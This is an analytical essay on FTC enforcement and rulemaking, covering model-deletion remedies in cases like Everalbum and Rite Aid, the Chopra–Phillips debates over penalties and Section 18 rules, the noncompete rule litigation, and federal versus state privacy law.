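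Phillips thought penalties were fair only if the company could have known in advance what would be penalised. He pointed out that highway signs set a limit of 65 miles an hour and do not tell people to drive at a "reasonable rate". Section 5 is closer to an instruction to drive at a reasonable rate. He was more comfortable with monetary remedies if a company had broken a specific rule or acted fraudulently or dishonestly.

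Phillips cited Justice Sotomayor's opinion in *Liu v. SEC* (2020) to show that disgorgement is a punishment. *Liu* is weaker support than he suggested, because the Court held that a regulator may obtain disgorgement as long as it does not exceed the wrongdoer's net profits and goes to victims. Sotomayor had called disgorgement a penalty three years earlier, in *Kokesh v. SEC*.

Phillips never applied this argument to models, but it seems to fit them in some ways. Deleting a model takes away a gain without repaying anyone, and the FTC did not allege that Everalbum's users had lost money. Everalbum also could not easily have foreseen the remedy, because it finished building its datasets in August 2019, before the FTC issued the Cambridge Analytica order that November.

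But Everalbum could have known its conduct was wrong without a regulator's guidance, because it had written the promise itself and had already given users in some places the choice it denied to the rest. Model deletion also does more than take past profits. It stops a company from continuing to use what it made from people's data, and injunctions are meant to stop conduct. *AMG* was about money and did not decide whether the FTC may order a company to delete a model. If anything, the ruling made deletion more useful to the agency, which now had few other ways to hold a company accountable for a first violation of Section 5.

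The most plausible reading is that Phillips accepted deletion for companies that broke a clear promise or a specific statute, as Everalbum and WW allegedly did, but would have opposed it for conduct that nobody had previously called unfair. That would make his votes consistent with his argument, though he may simply have thought these two settlements good enough to accept.

### A $10 million model

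A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of remedy matters. Suppose a company owns a facial recognition model worth $10 million. It got 1 percent of the training photos by deceiving users, none of whom lost any money. A model trained without those photos would be worth 1 percent less, or $9.9 million.

| Remedy | Cost to the company |
|---|---|
| Repay what consumers lost | $0 |
| Pay over the gain from the tainted photos | $100,000 |
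| Delete the model, then retrain on clean photos for $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Delete the model, then retrain on clean photos for $1 million | $1.1 million |
| Delete the model, with no way to retrain | $10 million |

Deletion costs the company its gain plus the cost of retraining, unless retraining would cost more than the new model is worth. The cost of retraining depends on computing costs, how many customers leave in the meantime, and whether the company recorded where each photo came from. It has little to do with how badly the company behaved. A company without those records may be unable to separate the photos it can still use from those it can't, in which case it will have to collect new ones.

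The gain is also hard to measure. Each extra photo usually improves a model less than the one before, so the last 1 percent of a large dataset may add almost nothing. But if those photos show people missing from public datasets, such as young children, they could be worth far more than $100,000.

A remedy based only on the money consumers lost is too weak here. The company would have to stop lying and delete the photos, but it would keep the model and pay nothing. Phillips could avoid this result by counting the loss of privacy as harm, but then somebody would have to put a dollar value on it. Disgorgement is stronger, but it leaves a company no worse off than if it had been honest, and some companies will never be caught. Chopra could defend deletion because it costs the company more than it gained and nobody has to calculate the gain first. Phillips's objection is strongest in the last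 row of the table, where a company loses a hundred times what it gained. An order that covers any model developed "in part" with the data does not prevent that.

The order seems to have done Everalbum little harm. The company said it had already deleted the data and algorithms by the time the order became final, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. It confirmed the deletion to the FTC in January 2022, after renaming itself Paravision. Experts told CyberScoop that the remedy is effective because it imposes significant costs on a company's business model. Everalbum's case is poor evidence for that, though it may be true of other companies.

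### Wider use under Lina Khan

Khan's FTC made model deletion a regular remedy. *Technology is at an Inflection Point* (2025), the FTC's summary of its technology work from June 2021 to January 2025, lists five companies or products that it placed under such orders: WW/Kurbo, the education platform Edmodo, Amazon's Alexa, the home camera maker Ring and the antivirus company Avast. Only the WW/Kurbo case came before Phillips left. Mintz reported that in July 2023 an FTC official called deletion a "significant part" of the agency's AI strategy.

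The agency then used deletion orders against a different kind of wrongdoing. In December 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Some of them faced extra surveillance, bans from stores or calls to the police. Everalbum's offence was how it got its data, but the main complaint against Rite Aid was about how it used the system, which the agency charged was unfair. The settlement required Rite Aid to delete the photos and videos it had collected or used with the system, along with any models derived from them.

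Lee's draft law review article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025) argues that this expansion has mixed up two remedies. Deleting a model because a company built it with unlawful data follows the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong, while deleting one because it hurts people is more like recalling a dangerous product. Rite Aid had obtained its system from another company, and Lee points out that the models derived from Rite Aid's data may not have included the one that made the mistakes. An order meant to protect shoppers could therefore have left the faulty model in use elsewhere.

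Lee also objects that deletion can hurt businesses that did nothing wrong. Many businesses may build products on one company's model, and they would all lose it if the FTC ordered its destruction, while the company that broke the law might lose little. The example of the $10 million model leaves out this harm. Lee's objection is a good reason to check who depends on a model before ordering its deletion, but it would apply less to a company like Everalbum, which trained the models itself and sold the resulting technology.

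### OkCupid and the present commission

The Republican commission has been more sparing with deletion orders. On 30 March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). He added that "all options are definitely on the table" but that a remedy has to solve the problem. The FTC's $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney in 2025 did not require deletion.

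On the day Meador spoke, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating app OkCupid in a case whose facts were close to Everalbum's. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had broken its own privacy policy by giving an outside company nearly three million users' photos, along with location data. OkCupid's founders had invested in that company. The settlement forbids OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they handle data, but they paid nothing and did not have to delete anything. The commissioners approved it 2–0.

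One difference from Everalbum helps explain this. Clarifai, the facial recognition company that received the photos, had trained the models, and the FTC did not accuse it of anything. The agency could still have required OkCupid to ask Clarifai to delete the photos, as it had required Rite Aid to ask outside companies to delete the data they received from it.

Clarifai deleted the photos anyway. It certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April and later told Congresswoman Lori Trahan that it had also deleted the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). Trahan called this "a step in the right direction" but said the FTC should never have settled for less.

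The agency may also be growing more doubtful about the kind of charge it brought against Everalbum. Mufarrige (2026), in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, argued that privacy is often a "secondary characteristic" of a product, so claims about it may be less likely to affect what people choose. Mufarrige was then the FTC's director of consumer protection and has since been nominated as a commissioner. A false claim is deceptive under Section 5 only if it is material, so on this view the FTC would have to show that users cared about a privacy promise to punish a company for breaking it. That would not be difficult in a case like Everalbum's, where the promise concerned the faces in people's family photos, but it could be harder if the promise was buried in a long privacy policy.

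## Who may write the rules: the FTC, Congress or the states

Everalbum paid no penalty, and Chopra blamed the FTC. Commissioners had approved scores of settlements over deceptive uses of personal data, and he saw no real dispute that the practices were illegal. But the commission had never restated those precedents in a Section 18 rule. Without one, Chopra wrote, the agency could not seek penalties for "even the most egregious offenses" when it first discovered them.

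Such a rule would mainly change the penalties for breaking the law, rather than what the law prohibits. Everalbum's alleged promise about facial recognition would have been deceptive even without the rule, but under it the company could have faced a penalty for a first offence. The FTC's other way to seek a first-offence penalty depends on an earlier litigated case, and privacy cases nearly always settle.

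The precedents were weaker than Chopra implied, since most are consent orders that no court has tested. This matters little for broken promises, which are plainly deceptive. It would matter more if the FTC restated unfairness settlements as rules, because a whole industry would then have to follow legal theories that a few companies had chosen not to fight.

Phillips agreed with the proposal's premise that penalties are fairest when a specific rule gives notice. He also accepted that the FTC may make rules on unfair or deceptive practices. But he thought Congress should decide how companies may use personal data, because the choice affects so much of the economy.

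### Chopra and Khan on competition rules

Chopra also wanted general rules against unfair methods of competition. He made the case in *Comment of Federal Trade Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2018), four months after he joined the FTC. Lina Khan, then a legal fellow in his office, helped him draft the comment, and they developed the argument in their 2020 article.

US antitrust law comes almost entirely from court decisions. In most cases judges apply the "rule of reason", weighing all the ways a practice helps or harms competition. Chopra thought this made the law unpredictable, because businesses had to piece it together from many judges' rulings on different facts. Litigation was also slow and expensive. A case could take ten years, and some economists charged more than $1,300 an hour to testify. Outsiders had little say in a lawsuit, whereas anyone can comment on a proposed rule.

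Joshua Wright, a former Republican commissioner, shared part of this diagnosis. He had complained that decades of cases had left the FTC's competition power a "boundless standard", though he wanted the agency to issue guidelines.

One of Chopra's examples was the noncompete clause, which stops employees from working for a rival for some time after they leave. Workers almost never challenge these clauses under antitrust law, partly because many contracts require private arbitration. Courts therefore have few chances to develop the law. Chopra said noncompetes covered roughly 60 million Americans, but the study he cited is about arbitration, and the FTC later estimated 30 million. He suggested a rule on when noncompetes are permissible, which could have been much narrower than a ban.

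Chopra relied on *National Petroleum Refiners Association v. FTC* (1973) for legal authority. The FTC had required gas stations to post octane ratings on their pumps, and refiners sued. The federal appeals court in Washington held that Section 6(g) lets the agency make binding rules as well as procedural ones. He thought a law Congress passed in 1975 supported his position. The House had proposed putting all FTC rules through the slower Section 18 procedure, but the final law applied that procedure only to rules on unfair or deceptive practices.

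He expected courts to defer to the FTC's reading of its own statute under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. He also expected lawsuits, but thought a good record of evidence would reduce the risk. But evidence about an industry doesn't help if a court decides that the agency lacks the power to make the rule.

### Phillips's answer

Phillips set out his objections in a 2022 American Enterprise Institute paper, *Against Antitrust Regulation*. He first argued that Section 5 provides only for case-by-case enforcement, and that a few words among the FTC's investigative powers, in Section 6(g), were too slight a basis for rules covering the whole economy. He quoted Justice Scalia's line that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes".

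Some of Phillips's best evidence came from the history of the FTC Act. In 1914 the House voted 50–18 against an amendment that would have let the new agency prohibit unfair competition by rule, and the Senate's bill did not mention rules. In 1922 the FTC told the public that it could not issue regulations "unconnected with any proceeding before it". It first claimed the power in 1962, according to TechFreedom (2021), a think tank that opposes competition rules. The appeals court in 1973 knew that the agency had earlier denied having this power, but did not consider that a problem.

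Phillips thought the court should have asked whether Congress had granted the power, rather than looking for "compelling evidence" that Congress had withheld it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming power over matters of vast economic and political significance to point to clear authorisation from Congress. Phillips argued that competition rules were such a matter. President Biden had already proposed them for data collection, noncompetes, app stores and the repair of phones and tractors. Even a reader who finds Chopra's interpretation natural could concede that Section 6(g) is hardly clear authorisation for all of that.

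Phillips also argued that Congress could not constitutionally give the FTC so much power. In *Schechter Poultry* (1935), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the president approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries. The Court distinguished the FTC Act because the FTC decided what was unfair in particular cases, on evidence, after a hearing and subject to review. Phillips reasoned that this distinction would disappear if the agency could make rules for the whole economy. *Regulating Beyond the Rule of Reason*, a law review article, also predicts that the Court would view competition rules as it viewed the industry codes in 1935. But the Court has not struck down a law for delegating too much power to an agency since the 1930s, and in 2025 it voted 6–3 to uphold a broad delegation to the Federal Communications Commission.

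Phillips's remaining objection was a practical one about what the FTC would have to prove. Under the rule of reason, a company can defend itself by showing that a practice helps competition. If a rule bans the practice, the FTC has to prove only that the company did it. Chopra wanted to avoid that part of the trial because it takes years and earns economists large fees, while Phillips wanted to keep it because some of the banned conduct will turn out to be harmless or useful.

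Who is right depends on the practice. Courts already condemn price fixing without weighing its benefits, since it almost never has any. Noncompetes vary more. One that binds a sandwich maker protects very little, but one that binds an engineer may protect trade secrets. Chopra pointed out that a rule could set a presumption instead of a ban, which would let the engineer's employer defend its clause. But a rule with more exceptions prevents less litigation.

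### The votes of July 2021

Khan became chair in June 2021. On 1 July she, Chopra and Slaughter outvoted Phillips and Wilson on two changes that made it easier to issue more rules.

One simplified the FTC's procedure for Section 18 rules:

- The chair, instead of the agency's chief administrative law judge, now chooses the officer who runs the hearing.
- The commissioners, instead of that officer, settle which facts are in dispute and who may cross-examine witnesses.
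- Staff no longer have to publish a report on the evidence, and the public no longer comments on that report or on the hearing officer's recommendations.

In the FTC's *Statement of the Commission Regarding the Adoption of Revised Section 18 Rulemaking* (2021), the majority blamed the FTC of the 1980s for adding steps that Congress had not required, which had convinced people that Section 18 was too slow to use. It said the remaining steps still gave the public more say than it gets at most agencies. The majority also wanted penalties for first-time violators, as Chopra had in Everalbum.

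*Dissenting Statement of Commissioners Christine S. Wilson and Noah Joshua Phillips* (2021) defended the safeguards by pointing to the FTC's rulemaking in the 1970s. The agency had tried, among much else, to ban all advertising on television programmes for children under eight. *The Washington Post* accused it of acting as a "national nanny", and businesses told Congress that the hearing officers were not independent. Congress responded in 1980 by adding procedural requirements. The dissenters thought a chair who picked the hearing officer could shape the evidence to suit the majority. They also objected that the FTC had not asked for public comment before making the change, and predicted that rules made under the new procedures would be easier to challenge in court.

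Later events support only part of this. In July 2025 an appeals court threw out an FTC rule that would have made subscriptions easier to cancel, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump FTC Moves to Stop Defending Worker Noncompete Rule*. The agency had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits that the Act requires for rules with an economic effect of $100 million or more a year. The FTC had estimated a smaller effect, but the hearing officer, a judge whom Khan had appointed, evidently acted independently and found that the rule would exceed the threshold. Congress had imposed the step that the FTC skipped, so the 2021 changes did not cause the defeat, but it does show that skipping a required step can get a rule thrown out.

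The other vote withdrew a bipartisan 2015 statement on how the FTC would use its power over unfair methods of competition. In it, the agency had said it would aim to promote consumer welfare, weigh harms against benefits much as courts do under the rule of reason, and usually rely on the Sherman and Clayton Acts instead when they were sufficient. The majority argued that by accepting these limits the FTC had given up a duty Congress assigned to it, and called the rule of reason "unwieldy".

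Phillips and Wilson (2021), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips and Christine S. Wilson*, agreed that Section 5 reaches further than the older antitrust laws. They wanted to know how much further, but the majority did not say. The majority's vote to withdraw existing guidance was awkward for Chopra, who had promised businesses clearer law. The FTC did not replace that guidance until November 2022.

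The dissenters, too, were wrong to warn that competition rules would let the FTC impose "massive civil penalties". A year later, Phillips argued the opposite in his American Enterprise Institute paper. He wrote that the original Act provided no fines for breaking a rule, which suggested that Congress had never meant the FTC to make binding ones. His later argument is better, because the Act's penalties for rule violations still cover only unfair or deceptive practices. Competition rules would therefore have done little to solve the problem Chopra complained of in Everalbum.

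### The 2022 privacy notice and the AI report

Chopra had already left the FTC when it opened its privacy rulemaking in August 2022. The agency put more than eighty questions to the public in its notice, *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022). One question, which closely matched what Chopra had asked for, was whether a rule should restate the ban on deceptive claims about data security so that the FTC could seek penalties for a first violation.

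Other questions went much further, to rules that would create new duties as well as new penalties for breaking existing ones. The FTC asked whether companies should collect only the data they need to provide the service a person wants, and whether firms in finance, healthcare, search or social media should be kept out of targeted advertising. It also asked whether companies should have to certify the accuracy of automated decisions in areas such as housing, credit and employment.

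Phillips dissented. In his Hudson Institute speech that October, he said a regulator should define a problem, propose a solution that fits it, and acknowledge what the solution would cost. He accused the FTC of ignoring the costs, and said it had painted common business practices "in an entirely negative light" and never recognised their benefits.

That was an exaggeration. The FTC acknowledged that personalisation could "in theory" benefit consumers, and it asked what people would lose if limits on data made free services less available. It also devoted six questions to costs and benefits. But it described the harms at length and the benefits in half a sentence, so Phillips had reason to doubt that it was open to either answer.

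He also called the omission a legal failure, because the FTC would have to prove that targeted advertising fails the unfairness test, which includes weighing benefits. The agency would need that proof for a final rule based on unfairness, but not for an advance notice, which exists to gather evidence.

That June, Phillips had dissented from an FTC report to Congress on artificial intelligence for much the same reason. Congress had asked whether AI could help identify and remove harmful material online. The FTC noted that fake reviews were still online and concluded that the technology was "still not good enough". Phillips asked, "Compared to what?" The agency had not examined how many fakes human reviewers catch, or at what cost. If software removes sixty of every hundred fake reviews and people with the same budget remove twenty, the software is better even though forty remain. Phillips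 feared that regulators would base sweeping rules on similarly one-sided accounts.

The privacy rulemaking had not reached its second stage, a proposed rule, when Khan's chairmanship ended in January 2025. The Republicans who replaced her have shown no interest in writing one. With no rule to review, no court has decided whether Section 18 lets the FTC limit targeted advertising.

The FTC also did not write the narrower privacy rule that Chopra wanted, though it used the same method against other practices. In 2024 it completed Section 18 rules against fake reviews and against impersonating businesses or government agencies. Both practices were already illegal, but the rules allowed the FTC to seek penalties for a first offence.

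### The noncompete rule in court

The FTC tested its power to make competition rules in April 2024, when it voted 3–2 along party lines to ban almost all noncompete clauses. Chopra and Phillips had both left the agency by then, but the rule brought their arguments before judges.

The FTC's ban on noncompete agreements never took effect. The tax firm Ryan sued in Texas, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce joined the case. They argued that the FTC had no authority to define unlawful methods of competition by rule, according to the National Law Review. In August 2024 the court agreed and set the rule aside nationwide. The judge relied on the same features of the FTC Act as Phillips had, including the position of Section 6(g) among the investigative powers and the lack of penalties for breaking a competition rule. She also found the ban unreasonably broad.

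Other judges were more sympathetic to the FTC's reading of the Act. A judge in Florida thought the agency had some power to make competition rules, but that a rule of this size needed clearer authorisation from Congress. He blocked it only for the company that had sued. A judge in Pennsylvania refused to block it, concluding that the FTC probably had the power it claimed.

The FTC appealed the Texas and Florida decisions, but after Republicans took control, it voted 3–1 on 5 September 2025 to drop both appeals, as reported in MLex's *US FTC withdraws defense of noncompete rule in 3-1 vote* (2025). Slaughter, whom a court had briefly reinstated, cast the only vote against. The appeals court in the Texas case dismissed the appeal three days later, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, making the judgment against the rule final.

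In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson Joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Ferguson and Holyoak (2025) traced the noncompete rule to "faculty-lounge musings", citing Chopra and Khan's article. They agreed that noncompetes can be harmful, but wanted to bring cases against particular employers and "leave the legislating" to Congress and the states. The day before their statement, the FTC had announced an order that stopped Gateway Services, a pet cremation company, from enforcing most of its noncompetes. Khan's commission had brought only four noncompete cases in four years, and Ferguson and Holyoak thought it should have spent its time bringing more. But the Gateway order covers only one employer, so it does not address Chopra's reason for proposing a rule, which was that single cases reach so few workers.

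One trial court has therefore accepted Phillips's reading of the statute, and another has accepted his argument about major questions in a preliminary ruling. No court relied on his constitutional argument, and no appeals court has reconsidered *National Petroleum Refiners*, which remains binding in Washington, D.C. A future commission could try again, but opponents would probably sue in Texas, as they did in 2024.

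### State laws or one national law

If the FTC doesn't write privacy rules, Congress or the states will have to. Phillips wanted Congress to do it. In the Hudson speech, he praised its work on the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bill that a House committee had approved that July. He liked that the bill covered small companies as well as large ones and dealt with business practices rather than singling out "Big Tech". He acknowledged that limits on data could entrench the biggest companies, since they can best afford to comply, and he thought elected legislators should make that tradeoff.

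The bill would also have overridden many state privacy laws. Phillips did not discuss this in the speech, but Chopra had already warned in January 2021 that "special interests" were lobbying for a federal law that would "delete" state protections, and had urged Congress to resist them. He cited Everalbum, which had treated users better in states with biometric laws.

The two positions are partly compatible. Congress could set a national minimum and let states go further, which would meet Chopra's objection. But companies would still have to follow different laws in different states, and the burden would fall hardest on the small firms Phillips worried about. A single law that overrides the states would avoid this, but if Congress made it too weak, states couldn't strengthen it.

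Chopra did not favor state laws in everything he proposed. Ferguson and Holyoak complained that the noncompete rule displaced laws in 46 states. Chopra could defend both positions by saying that federal law should raise protection and never lower it, but that would not satisfy a state that had deliberately chosen to allow noncompetes.

The bill Phillips praised never reached a vote in the full House, and a successor stalled in 2024. Meanwhile, about twenty states have passed general privacy laws. New Mexico won in court against Meta under its ordinary consumer protection law, without needing a general privacy law.
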